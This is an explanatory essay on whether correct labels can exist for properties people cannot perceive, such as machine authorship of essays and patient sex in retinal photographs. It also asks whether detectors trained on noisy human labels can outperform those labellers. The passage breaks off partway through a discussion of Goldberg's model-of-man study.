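# Can there be labelled data for properties people cannot detect, and can detectors be more accurate than people?

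## What is a label, and why would human ability seem to limit it?

In supervised learning, a program learns to sort examples from ones that somebody has already sorted. A spam filter learns from emails marked "spam" or "not spam", and a program for reading X-rays learns from images marked with a diagnosis. These marks are called labels. Developers need them both to train the program and to test it on new examples. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a practical guide to building such systems, Ng (2018) gives the supply of labels as one reason why tasks that people do well are easier to automate. For example, people recognise cats, so they can label pictures of cats accurately. Accurate labels are harder to get for properties that people recognise badly or not at all.

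For example, a folder might hold 200 shuffled essays with the names removed, 100 written by people and 100 by a language model (a program that generates text). The property to detect is "a machine wrote this essay". Each essay has or lacks this property, whatever anyone believes. A label is a recorded statement that an essay has or lacks the property, and it can be wrong. An annotator is a person who labels an essay by reading it. A detector is any procedure that takes an essay and returns a verdict, whether a teacher or a piece of software carries it out.

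An independent label comes from something other than a judgment of the essay, such as a log on the computer that produced it. Ng makes the same distinction in a letter to readers, *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*. A person who labels photographs of phones as scratched or unscratched works from the same kind of picture the algorithm will get. A person who labels an X-ray as showing cancer may also have a biopsy result, while the algorithm gets only the X-ray.

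Ground truth means the labels that developers treat as correct in training or testing. The phrase comes from remote sensing, where it meant conditions on the surface beneath an aircraft or satellite. Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, traced it to CIA documents from early 1964 on aerial reconnaissance. He regards it as a colloquialism for "the accepted reference value", a measurement that people trust more than the one being tested.

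Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, go further and argue that every ground truth results from choices that could have been made differently. One of their examples is a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types with 74% accuracy. When its developers merged the types into 5 and trained a new classifier, accuracy rose to 92%. The essay folder involves choices too, since someone has to decide what to do with an essay that a student drafted and a machine rewrote. But once they have settled the definition, the correct label depends on who wrote the essay, which they don't choose.

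### The sceptical argument

Högberg and colleagues mention in passing the "conundrum" of using human-made ground truth to train and evaluate a system that should surpass the same human ability. Spelled out for the folder, it runs like this:

1. The labels come from people who read the essays and judge them.
2. People cannot tell machine-written essays from human-written ones.
3. So the labels are guesses, with no connection to who wrote what.
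4. So a detector that learns from these labels cannot do better than guessing.
5. And if some detector did do better, nobody could tell, because the only thing to check it against is the same set of guesses.

Simple arithmetic confirms step 5. If the labels are coin flips, a perfect detector will agree with them on about 100 of the 200 essays, as would a second coin. In general, if a label is right with probability *q*, a detector is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are unrelated, the two agree with probability *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*). When *q* = 0.5, this equals 0.5 whatever the value of *a*, so the test cannot distinguish an accurate detector from a useless one.

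Ng's letter describes a milder form of the same problem. If one person labels phones for scratches and a second person disagrees about one phone in ten, developers will report "human-level performance" of 90%. An algorithm that reaches 91% has matched the first labeller slightly more often than the second labeller did, but whether it is better at finding scratches remains unknown. Ng advises getting the labellers to agree on a standard, such as counting only scratches of at least 1.5 mm. This is good advice for scratches, where the threshold is partly a convention, but it doesn't apply to authorship. Annotators could all adopt the rule that any essay containing the word "testament" is machine-written, agree with each other perfectly, and still be wrong about who wrote the essays.

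Steps 3 to 5 follow if every label really is a coin flip. The premises are more doubtful, and the numbered steps don't list them all. One is that labels come only from people judging the essays, although they might also come from a log or a biopsy. Another is that people have no ability to judge the essays, when the evidence might only show that they judge poorly. If the labels are even slightly better than guesses, the argument also requires that a learner cannot become more accurate than the labels it learned from. The last premise is that whoever checks the detector has no better labels than whoever trained it.

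### Measuring how well anyone can tell

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. Chance level is the accuracy of guessing, which is 50% when the two classes are equally common. If a machine wrote only 10 of 200 essays, a judge who calls every essay human-written is 95% accurate but misses all 10. Researchers therefore usually report both the true positive rate, which is the share of machine-written essays that the judge flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of human-written essays that the judge flags.

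In the first experiment in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), nine annotators tried to pick out AI-generated articles. The four who did not use language models, or used them only for things other than writing, had a true positive rate of 56.7% and a false positive rate of 52.5%. The five with a lot of experience of writing with language models had rates of 92.7% and 3.3%. The table applies these rates to the folder of 100 machine-written and 100 human-written essays, rounded to whole essays, and adds two judges who know nothing.

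| Judge | Machine-written essays flagged (of 100) | Human-written essays flagged (of 100) | Correct verdicts (of 200) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Someone who flags every essay | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Annotators who don't write with language models | 57 | 53 | 104 | 52% |
| Annotators who often write with language models | 93 | 3 | 190 | 95% |

A true positive rate, whether high or low, means little by itself. A judge who flags everything, for example, has a perfect one. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a systematic review of 30 studies of people trying to recognise AI-made content, Ramos (2026) lists a study in which language instructors had a 28% chance of correctly identifying machine translations. Ramos treats this as an accuracy far below chance, but the wording suggests a true positive rate. If so, the instructors may simply have been reluctant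 to accuse anyone, and their false positive rate would be needed to tell.

Many judges score how strongly they suspect that an essay is machine-written instead of answering yes or no. The usual measure for these judges is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). It is the probability that the judge gives a higher score to a randomly chosen machine-written essay than to a randomly chosen human-written one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When a judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, the AUROC equals (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2, which is the accuracy when the two classes are equally common.

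Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran a test much like the folder example. They asked five admissions officers at an American public policy school to rate up to 100 application essays each on a six-point scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". Half of the essays were probably machine-written. The officers reached an AUROC of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.75), which means that when one essay was taken from each half, they rated the probably machine-written one as more likely to be AI about 70% of the time.

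However, nobody knew for certain who had written these essays. The "true" classes came from GPTZero, a commercial detection program, so the 0.70 measures how far the officers agree with GPTZero. Isley and colleagues have some grounds for trusting the program when it flags an essay, because it flagged almost none of the essays from the years before ChatGPT. But this is evidence only about false positives, and they warn that such programs may miss a good deal of machine-written text. It is also unclear whether GPTZero's mistakes would raise or lower the figure. Mistakes unrelated to the officers' own would move it towards 0.5, but if the officers and the program both respond to the same polished style, it would be too high.

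### Why "at chance" does not mean zero

Step 2 of the sceptical argument usually rests on studies that found human accuracy "not significantly different from chance". This phrase means that the data would not be surprising if people were guessing, but the data might be equally unsurprising if people had a modest ability. Suppose a judge whose true accuracy is 55% gives 100 verdicts. In a two-sided test at the usual 5% threshold, at least 61 must be correct for the result to differ significantly from guessing, which would happen only about one time in seven. The other six times, the study would report a null result even though the judge can tell the essays apart slightly better than chance.

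This problem is widespread in research on unconscious learning. In one popular experiment, people search for a letter T among many Ls and get faster on layouts that are repeated. The experimenters then ask which layouts look familiar, and if the answers are no better than chance, they conclude that the learning was unconscious. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, collected 181 statistical analyses of such awareness tests from 73 studies. They found that 21.5% of the tests differed significantly from chance, when only about 5% would have done so by accident if everyone had been guessing. When they excluded the significant results and pooled the other 78.5%, people still did slightly but clearly better than chance. They also cite an experiment in which a test was null with 24 trials and significant with 96. According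 to *Regressive research*, a later paper on the same problem, the average power of these tests was about 0.2, so a typical test would have detected a real effect one time in five.

Research on AI-made content seems to have the same weakness. In 17 of the 30 studies in Ramos's review, the researchers said they were not confident that people beat chance, and accuracy in those studies ranged from 28% to 67%. The 67% came from six athletes and coaches judging training plans. Ramos computes confidence intervals from the number of raters, because most studies did not report results for each person. With only six raters, the interval runs from about 30% to about 90%, so the study provides little evidence about whether coaches can recognise AI-made plans.

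A narrow interval around 50% supports the claim that people's ability is tiny in that setting, although no amount of data can show that it is exactly zero. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which accuracy on AI-generated self-presentations was 50–52%, which is fairly described as "close to guessing". Large samples can also reveal small departures from chance. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared pairs of submissions, one by a writer who had seen a warning about AI detection and one by a writer who had not, and chose the one that seemed human-written. They picked the warned writer's text 54% of the time. Over 1,999 comparisons, guessing would produce a split at least that uneven about once in four thousand tries. This gives an idea of how much data is needed to detect a difference of four points, but it doesn't measure detection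 accuracy, because the judges were choosing between two people's submissions.

Averages can also mislead because a group can average 50% while half its members are truly above chance and the other half truly below it, as Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues (2026) point out in *Increasing power for detecting awareness*. A person who is reliably below chance has noticed a real difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps by assuming that a machine wrote the clumsier prose. Reversing that person's answers would give usable labels if somebody knew to reverse them.

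### Four meanings of "people cannot detect it"

So far "people" has meant whoever took part in a study. The claim that people cannot detect a property can mean at least four things, with very different consequences for labels.

The claim that people cannot detect a property may mean only that untrained people cannot. For machine-written text this seems roughly right, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites research in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. But the frequent users in the table did far better, apparently because they had learned which words and phrases language models overuse, while the less experienced annotators treated any fancy word as a sign of a machine. Five people judging one set of articles is a small basis for a general claim about frequent users, but it is enough to show that some annotators can label a folder well even when most readers cannot.

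The claim that people cannot detect a property may mean that experts cannot, in which case the kind of expertise matters. In Ramos's review, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not distinguish AI-written advice from their colleagues' advice, and eight spine surgery faculty and fellows could not pick out AI-written personal statements. Knowing psychotherapy or surgery does not necessarily make someone good at recognising a language model's prose. In the same review, two raters for a physical therapy programme identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. These groups are too small to show much about experts in general.

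A much stronger claim is that nobody can determine the label from the example alone, because the information isn't in it. Högberg and colleagues describe a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars, in which a crater counted as fresh only if an earlier image showed the same spot without it. Nobody, however skilled, can tell from a single later photograph whether a crater is new, but anyone can see it with both images. (Some new craters were probably labelled "not fresh" because no suitable earlier image existed.) Similarly, if a student could just as well have written an essay word for word, nobody can tell from the text alone who produced it, and the label would have to come from a record of who did.

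Finally, it may be impossible for anyone to find out the correct label. A well-known set of mushroom data from 1981 comes close to this. Its compiler put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the "poisonous" class, and no record survives of which ones they were, so nobody can now separate them from the known poisonous ones using the data alone. A toxicologist could in principle still test the species. For an anonymous essay with no drafts, no log and no witness, there may be nothing left to test. Only this last situation could rule out every source of labels, and even then perhaps only for the essays whose history is gone. Anyone can still build a new labelled set by recording where each essay came from as they collect it.

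## How can examples be labelled correctly when nobody can see the property in them?

Recording where an essay came from gives a correct label because the person who assembles the folder has information that the detector won't be given. People can get such information by making the example themselves, measuring the same object by another method, waiting for an outcome, or checking a result with a formal procedure. Medicine has some of the best-documented cases, because hospitals keep records about the people in their images.

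### Where independent labels come from

When people make an example on purpose, they know its label before the example exists. A developer who sends a prompt to a language model and saves the reply knows that a machine wrote it. Much of the research on AI-made text relies on this, often by pairing human and machine articles. The labels can still be wrong if somebody mixes up the files. The human labels are also less reliable than the machine ones because they depend on the contributors' honesty. A student who sells an essay to a research project may have asked a chatbot to write it. Essays from before chatbots existed avoid this problem, but they mention older events, so a detector could learn to recognize an essay's age instead of its authorship.

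A biopsy is the usual example of measuring the same object by another method. A pathologist labels a shadow on an X-ray by examining cells from the same spot. Assuming the biopsy method itself has been validated, the label is trustworthy to the extent that whatever makes the shadow ambiguous does not affect the cells. The label will be wrong if the needle missed the tumour or the laboratory swapped two samples. Since doctors mostly take biopsies from patients who already look ill, cancers that cast no suspicious shadow tend to go unlabelled.

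Blood tests, genetic tests and official records work in much the same way. A record can also be accurate about something slightly different from the property. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues tried to predict age from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. They had only the birth years of participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, so the ages used as labels could be off by up to a year.

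Some of their other labels came from events after the photograph was taken. UK Biobank follows its participants' hospital admissions and deaths, so no doctor had to judge a retina to produce these labels. Poplin and colleagues used them to train a model to predict who would have a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, within five years. The model reached an AUROC of 0.70, against 0.72 for SCORE, a European risk calculator. Only 150 people in the test group had an event, so neither figure is precise. Outcome labels also take a long time to collect, and they record the event, which may differ from the condition of interest. For example, a patient with badly narrowed arteries is labelled "no event" if drugs prevent a heart attack.

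A formal check suits properties with exact definitions. Few people can see that 8,633 is not a prime number, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 and confirm it. A program can check a long proof line by line, and a developer can run code on test cases. These labels are trustworthy because each step is mechanical and anyone can repeat it. When they are wrong, it is often because the formal statement differs from what people meant. For example, a sorting program may pass every test and still crash on an empty list because nobody tested that case. The larger limitation is that most properties, including cancer and authorship, have no such procedure.

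### Sex in photographs of the retina

Ophthalmologists aren't trained to tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, and they do it poorly (Ilanchezian, 2021). But the patient's sex is usually in the medical record, so an archive of retinal photographs is already labelled by sex.

Poplin and colleagues (2018) used two such archives to train neural networks, which are programs that adjust millions of internal numbers until their outputs match the labels. The training data were about 1.78 million photographs of 284,335 patients, 48,101 from UK Biobank and 236,234 from EyePACS, an American service that screens people for diabetic eye disease. They tested the networks on different patients, 12,026 from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS. For predicting sex, the AUROC was 0.97 in both groups.

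The result is also evidence that the labels are good. If a fraction *e* of the records give the wrong sex, at random, a detector that sees only the photographs cannot predict which ones are wrong, so even a perfect detector would score only about 1 − *e* against these labels. A measured AUROC of 0.97 therefore implies that at most about 3% of the records are wrong in this way.

Outsiders could not use the original model, so other groups built their own. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) reached 82.9% accuracy with UK Biobank photographs alone. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) also tested its model on photographs from outside the collection it was trained on. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk,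 Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) studied a varied population of clinic patients. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) used only a few thousand photographs, all of healthy eyes.

| Study | Photographs | Result for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 for training | AUROC 0.97 in both test groups |
| Korot and colleagues | 173,819 for training | AUROC 0.93; 78.6% accuracy on 252 outside photographs |
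| Munk and colleagues | 135,667 in total | AUROC 0.80 |
| Delavari and colleagues (2023) | 3,306 for training | AUROC 0.66 and 0.73 on photographs from two sources |

More training data seems to help a great deal. But Munk and colleagues had nearly as many photographs as Korot and colleagues and got a clearly lower score, perhaps because their patients were more varied.

If the men in an archive have worse diabetic eye damage than the women, a network could score well at telling them apart by grading the damage. To guard against this, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues selected 2,967 photographs of damaged eyes so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, severity of damage and long-term blood sugar (*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, 2025). Two networks still reached AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The matching was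 imperfect, since 9% of the women's photographs and 16% of the men's came from white patients. However, a detector using only the patient's ethnicity would have been right about 54% of the time, compared with 66% and 69% for the networks.

### Teaching people to see the difference

In their 2023 study, Delavari and colleagues also wanted to know what their network had detected and whether doctors could learn it. They made images showing which regions of a photograph influenced the network's answer, and they altered photographs so that the network would classify them as more male or more female. The male versions seemed to have more prominent blood vessels and a more prominent optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

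They turned these impressions into 14 specific hypotheses and tested them on 100 new photographs, where nine showed a significant difference. They then tested those nine on another 400 photographs, and five held up. Men's retinas had a greater total length of vessels, more branches, more junctions, denser vessels in the upper quarter nearest the temple, and a darker area around the optic disc. All five differences are small. The largest is about 0.3 standard deviations, so men and women overlap heavily on each measure.

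Next, they showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of retinal photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, and asked them to choose the man's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time, and 31 people with no experience of such photographs were right 52.0% of the time. Neither result differed significantly from guessing. The published mean and spread imply a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 54% for the ophthalmologists, so any ability they had was slight.

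Both groups then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation on the new features and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Afterwards the ophthalmologists were right 65.9% of the time and the novices 66.2%. Accuracy on such pairs can be compared with an AUROC, and the network had reached 0.66 and 0.73, so people matched or nearly matched the detector they had learned from. They were still far less accurate than the network trained on 500 times as much data, which reached 0.97.

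Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with sexing day-old chicks, where novices matched professionals after someone explained which feature to look for.

Dieck and colleagues had less success with an online quiz. It taught people to look at the angle between two veins, gave them 50 practice photographs with feedback, and tested them on 50 more. About 210 people finished it, with an average accuracy of 54%, which was only slightly better than guessing, though the difference was statistically significant. The quiz was harder than the pairs test because people had to judge each photograph on its own. The best participants scored around 70%, but this could be partly luck. If 210 people guessed on 50 photographs each, the chance that at least one of them would score 70% or more is about one in two.

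People still don't know everything the best networks use to judge sex. In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a formula based on hand-measured features, such as vessel angles, the shape of the optic disc and colour, reached an AUROC of about 0.78 in young adults, well above chance but well below the best networks' 0.97. One plausible explanation has also failed. In most women's cells, one of the two X chromosomes is switched off at random, which might leave a visible pattern in the retina. Dieck and colleagues tested this on 36 photographs of people with Turner syndrome, who have only one X chromosome and so could not have the pattern. Their network still classified 33 of the 36 as female.

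The claim that ophthalmologists cannot tell a patient's sex from the retina was true when researchers measured it, but no longer quite true fifteen minutes later. The change depended on correct labels from the medical records. Without a source of labels outside the images, nobody could have trained the network, checked the 14 hypotheses, or told people which of their practice answers were right.

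### Self-reported race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, similarly trained networks to identify patients' race from chest X-rays. They used three collections from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta, with about 680,000 images of 209,000 patients in total. The AUROC for identifying Asian, Black or White patients was between 0.97 and 0.99 when a network was tested on the collection it had trained on, and between 0.91 and 0.98 when it was tested on another. Networks that separated Black from White patients reached 0.96 on chest CT scans from the collection they had trained on, 0.87 and 0.90 on CT scans from elsewhere, and 0.81 on mammograms.

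The labels were the patients' own reports of their race. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social category and warn that it is a poor guide to genetic ancestry. Self-reported race was the right label for their purpose because they were worried about discrimination, which depends on how people identify themselves and how others see them. But the Stanford collection had no recorded race for 28% of its patients, and the researchers left out Hispanic patients because the hospitals recorded them inconsistently.

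There is much less evidence about human ability here than in the retina case. Gichoya and colleagues refer to a "widely held, but tacit, belief among radiologists" that identifying race from medical images is almost impossible. The belief may well be correct, but they describe no experiment in which radiologists tried, so the paper is not a measured comparison of radiologists with networks.

Most of the paper is a search for an explanation. Perhaps the networks were estimating body weight, or recognising diseases that are more common in one group. To test this, Gichoya and colleagues tried to predict race from the suspected clue alone, without the image:

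| Information available | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| The chest X-ray itself | 0.97–0.99 |

The researchers also removed suspected clues to race from the images. Dimming the brightest parts, to hide differences in bone density, left the AUROC for Black patients at about 0.95. Among patients with no diagnosis, it was still 0.91 to 0.95. Blurring and added noise reduced performance, but it stayed above chance even on images of 4 × 4 pixels. When everything except fine texture was filtered out, the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays, but the networks could still predict race from them.

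Race prediction was worse when Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on a dataset in which the groups had equal rates of disease, with an AUROC of only 0.75. The drop may come from having less training data, since balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, but disease may also matter more than the other tests suggest. Gichoya and colleagues also cite a smaller study of 1,296 chest X-rays in which race prediction reached only 0.66.

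*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a different result for ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and generalized poorly to other institutions, and the experiments suggested that the networks were inferring race from other characteristics that differ between groups. This doesn't refute the X-ray findings, since a heart ultrasound contains different information from a chest X-ray. But it shows that predicting race at one hospital isn't enough to establish that the images contain a general sign of it.

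### When the detector learns the camera

A detector can learn the wrong thing even when every label is correct. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 retinal photographs of women, all from camera A, and 1,000 of men, with 200 from camera A and 800 from camera B. Camera A gives pictures a slightly redder tint, and the detector learns only that a reddish picture shows a woman.

| Test photographs | Women flagged as women | Men flagged as women | Accuracy | AUROC |
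|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's whole collection | 1,000 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 90% | 0.90 |
| Only its camera A photographs | 1,000 of 1,000 | 200 of 200 | 83% | 0.50 |
| A new clinic with only camera A | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 50% | 0.50 |
| A new clinic with only camera B | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 50% | 0.50 |

The network appears to work very well at the hospital but is useless anywhere else. Testing it on held-out photographs from the hospital wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would have the same mix of cameras. Testing it only on photographs from camera A does reveal it, because the AUROC falls to 0.50, which is no better than chance. Accuracy on those photographs is still 83%, but only because five in six of them show women.

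This check is possible only because 200 men were photographed with camera A. If all the men had been photographed with camera B, sex and camera would coincide exactly, and no analysis of these 2,000 photographs could determine which of the two the network had learned. To find out, the hospital would have to photograph some men with camera A.

The same reasoning applies to the retina studies. UK Biobank photographed all its participants with one model of camera, so the camera model cannot explain the AUROC of 0.97 that Poplin and colleagues found in that group. In the EyePACS data, a network might in principle benefit from differences between clinics, which use several makes of camera.

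Clues that patients bring with them are harder to rule out. Dieck and colleagues mention a half-serious suggestion that the network was picking up traces of mascara or eyelashes. Such traces would appear whatever the camera or hospital, so testing on new collections wouldn't reveal that the network relied on them. The differences in blood vessels show that the retina itself contains some information about sex, but they don't prove that a network with an AUROC of 0.97 uses only that information.

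For the X-rays, Gichoya and colleagues trained networks on images from a single type of equipment and a single hospital, and the networks still performed well. They also tested whether a network relied on the small markers that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, reports that they divided each image into a grid of nine squares and blanked out one square at a time. The AUROC for separating White patients from the rest stayed at 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square they removed, so the network cannot have depended on a marker in one corner. When they kept only one square, the AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.88, depending on the square.

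Each of these tests deals with a clue that somebody thought of. Testing on images from other hospitals can also expose clues that nobody suspected, but only if those clues differ between the hospitals.

### Constructed examples and natural ones

Badly collected examples can give the detector a clue that won't be there later. Examples made for the purpose can do this too, even when they are made carefully. The machine-written half of the essay folder might all come from one language model and one prompt, with perfect spelling and nearly equal lengths. A student who uses a chatbot may choose another model, rewrite half the sentences and add a few typing errors. Even though every label in the folder is correct, a detector that scores 99% on it may still miss most of the machine-written essays that students hand in.

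Högberg and colleagues describe some public collections of MRI scans that had gone through undocumented processing, which made the scans artificially easy for a program to work with. When researchers applied a model to newly collected scans, its performance dropped by 47%. A mismatch between training data and other data can also be deliberate. In the 1990s, the makers of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, shrank their images from 128 × 128 pixels to 28 × 28 because computers were slow. Thousands of digit-reading programs trained on the small images cannot read the originals.

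The proportions in constructed sets are usually wrong as well. The annotators who often write with language models flag 93% of machine-written essays and 3.3% of human-written ones. In the folder, where half of the essays are machine-written, about 97% of their accusations would be right. If a school received 10,000 essays, of which 100 were machine-written, annotators with the same rates would flag 93 of the machine-written essays and 327 of the human-written ones, and only 22% of their accusations would be right.

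The obvious remedy is to label some natural examples, but independent labels are hardest to get for these. A teacher who receives an essay usually doesn't know for certain where it came from, as a developer who made it would. Medical archives are unusual because their images come from real patients and include records of age and sex. For essays, somebody would have to record how ordinary students write, for instance by logging their keystrokes. Students who know about the logging might write differently, and a student could still type out a chatbot's answer.

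## Can a detector trained on people's mistaken labels become more accurate than those people?

When an essay has no log or a patient has no biopsy, developers may have only people's judgments to train a detector on. If those judgments are pure guesses, step 4 of the sceptical argument is correct and the detector cannot do better than guessing. But if the judgments are even slightly better than guesses, the detector can become much more accurate than the people who made them, depending mostly on what kind of mistakes those people make.

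### Why random mistakes cancel out

Suppose annotators read a large pile of essays and give each one the wrong label with probability *r*, regardless of what the essay is like. This is random label error: the features of an example have no effect on whether its label is wrong. Now take all the essays that contain a certain phrase, and let *p* be the share of them that a machine wrote. One of these essays can get the label "machine" in two ways. Either a machine wrote it and the annotator was right, which has probability *p*(1 − *r*), or a person wrote it and the annotator was wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)*r*. The share of these essays with the label "machine" is therefore

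*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r* = (1 − 2*r*)*p* + *r*

If the phrase is the only clue, the most accurate rule is to answer "machine" when *p* is above 0.5 and "human" when it is below. When *p* is 0.5, the formula gives 0.5, whatever the value of *r*. As long as *r* is less than 0.5, the share of "machine" labels rises with *p*. That share is therefore above 0.5 exactly when *p* is, so with enough labels, a program trained only on the mistaken labels will learn the same rule as one trained on the correct labels.

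The mistakes make the differences smaller, however. If a machine wrote 60% of the essays that contain the phrase, annotators who are right 55% of the time will label 51% of them "machine". In a sample of *n* essays, the standard error of this share is about 0.5/√*n*, so it takes about 100 essays for 60% to be two standard errors above one half, and about 10,000 for 51%. An error rate of *r* multiplies the difference from one half by 1 − 2*r*. Because the standard error falls only with the square root of the sample size, the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2*r*)².

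| Annotators' accuracy | 1 − 2*r* | Essays labelled "machine" when a machine wrote 60% | Examples needed, compared with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 58% | 1.6 times as many |
| 70% | 0.4 | 54% | 6 times |
| 55% | 0.1 | 51% | 100 times |
| 52% | 0.04 | 50.4% | 625 times |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | No number is enough |

Even labels that are only 55% accurate are therefore useful if there are enough of them. If a detector needs 10,000 correctly labelled essays, a million essays with 55% accurate labels would also be enough, although few developers could pay people to read that many.

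Real annotators rarely make both kinds of mistake equally often. If they flag a share *t* of machine-written essays and a share *f* of human-written ones, the formula becomes (*t* − *f*)*p* + *f*. The annotators who don't write with language models had rates of 56.7% and 52.5%. If their mistakes were otherwise random, the share of "machine" labels would never fall below 52.5%, even for human-written essays, so a detector with a cutoff of 50% would flag every essay. Essays more likely to come from a machine would still get more "machine" labels, so the detector would rank them correctly and its AUROC would not fall. The cutoff would only have to move to 54.6%, halfway between the two rates. Developers could work out this cutoff if they knew the annotators' error rates, or roughly what share of the essays a machine wrote. With a difference of only 4.2 points between the rates, they would need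 almost 570 times as many examples.

### When the detector learns the mistake

Those annotators' mistakes weren't random, though, because they took any fancy word as a sign of a machine. Wrong labels that recur on a certain kind of example are called systematic label errors. The formula still applies to each kind of essay separately, with its own value of *r*. Given enough data, a flexible detector will learn the majority label for each kind. Mistakes can therefore be more common on some kinds of essay than on others without lasting harm, as long as no kind has more than half of its labels wrong. If one does, the detector learns the mistake, and more data of the same sort reinforces it.

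Suppose a pile of essays contains equal numbers of the four kinds in the table below, and the text has enough clues to tell them apart. Three groups of annotators are each right 60% of the time, but they make different mistakes.

| Annotators' mistakes | Right on ornate machine essays | Right on plain human essays | Right on ornate human essays | Right on plain machine essays | Annotators' accuracy | Detector's accuracy |
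|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Partly systematic | 80% | 80% | 55% | 25% | 60% | 75% |
| Strongly systematic | 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% | 60% | 50% |

In the last row, the detector is less accurate than its annotators. They sometimes recognise that a person wrote an ornate essay, but the detector never does because it follows the majority of labels.

Testing the detector on more labels from the same annotators would hide the problem. In the last row, the detector agrees with 80% of their labels, while a perfect detector would agree with only 60%, so developers who relied on this test would choose the useless detector over the perfect one.

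### Digits with mostly wrong labels

In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of random label errors using MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They replaced some of the training labels with randomly chosen wrong digits, trained a small neural network, and tested it on 10,000 correctly labelled images. They replaced the labels once, before training, so the network could not average out the errors by seeing the same image with different labels.

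The network misclassified 1.01% of the test images when its training labels were correct, 2.29% when half of those labels were wrong, and only 8.23% when 80% were wrong.

Even when 80% of the labels are wrong, they are still informative because the errors are spread over the nine other digits. An image of a 7 has a 20% chance of the label "7" and about a 9% chance of each other label, so "7" is still more than twice as common as any other label for 7s. The labels become useless only when 90% are wrong, since all ten digits are then equally likely. Guan and colleagues found that the network's error rate rises abruptly once the labels become extremely unreliable. If the mistakes instead all went the same way, so that most 7s had the label "1", the network would learn to call them 1s.

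Guan and colleagues also estimated how many unreliable labels one correct label is worth. They used mutual information, which measures how much a label reduces uncertainty about the true class. By this measure, 60,000 labels that are 20% accurate should be worth about 1,150 correct ones, and in practice about 1,000 correct labels gave a similar result. For two equally common classes, the same measure makes one correct label worth about 138 labels that are 55% accurate, or about 867 that are 52% accurate. These figures are about 1.4 times those from the rule above, which is a rough guide.

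Doctors' mistakes are less regular than artificial ones. Guan and colleagues trained networks to grade retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, using grades from many doctors. Two doctors gave a photograph the same grade 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded the same photograph again later repeated the first grade 70.7% of the time. A network trained on the doctors' average opinion disagreed with a committee of three specialists on 23.8% of test photographs. Another network, which predicted each doctor's grades separately and then combined the predictions, giving some doctors more weight than others, disagreed with the committee on 20.6%. This shows that knowing who gave a label can make mistaken labels more useful, but not whether the network graded better than the doctors who trained it.

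### A formula that predicts better than its expert

The 70.7% figure shows that a doctor's grades depend partly on the day. A formula that imitates the doctor's usual reasoning leaves out this variation, so it may be more accurate than the doctor.

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between clinicians and statistical formulas, and the formula was at least as accurate in every one. Developers normally fit such formulas to the true outcomes, but often there is no record of these. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a formula fitted only to an expert's judgments could be more accurate than that expert.

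Goldberg used data that Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients, whom their hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. Each patient had scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used these scores to rate how likely each patient was to be psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula, which multiplies each of the 11 scores by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights to predict the psychologist's ratings as closely as possible, without using the diagnoses.

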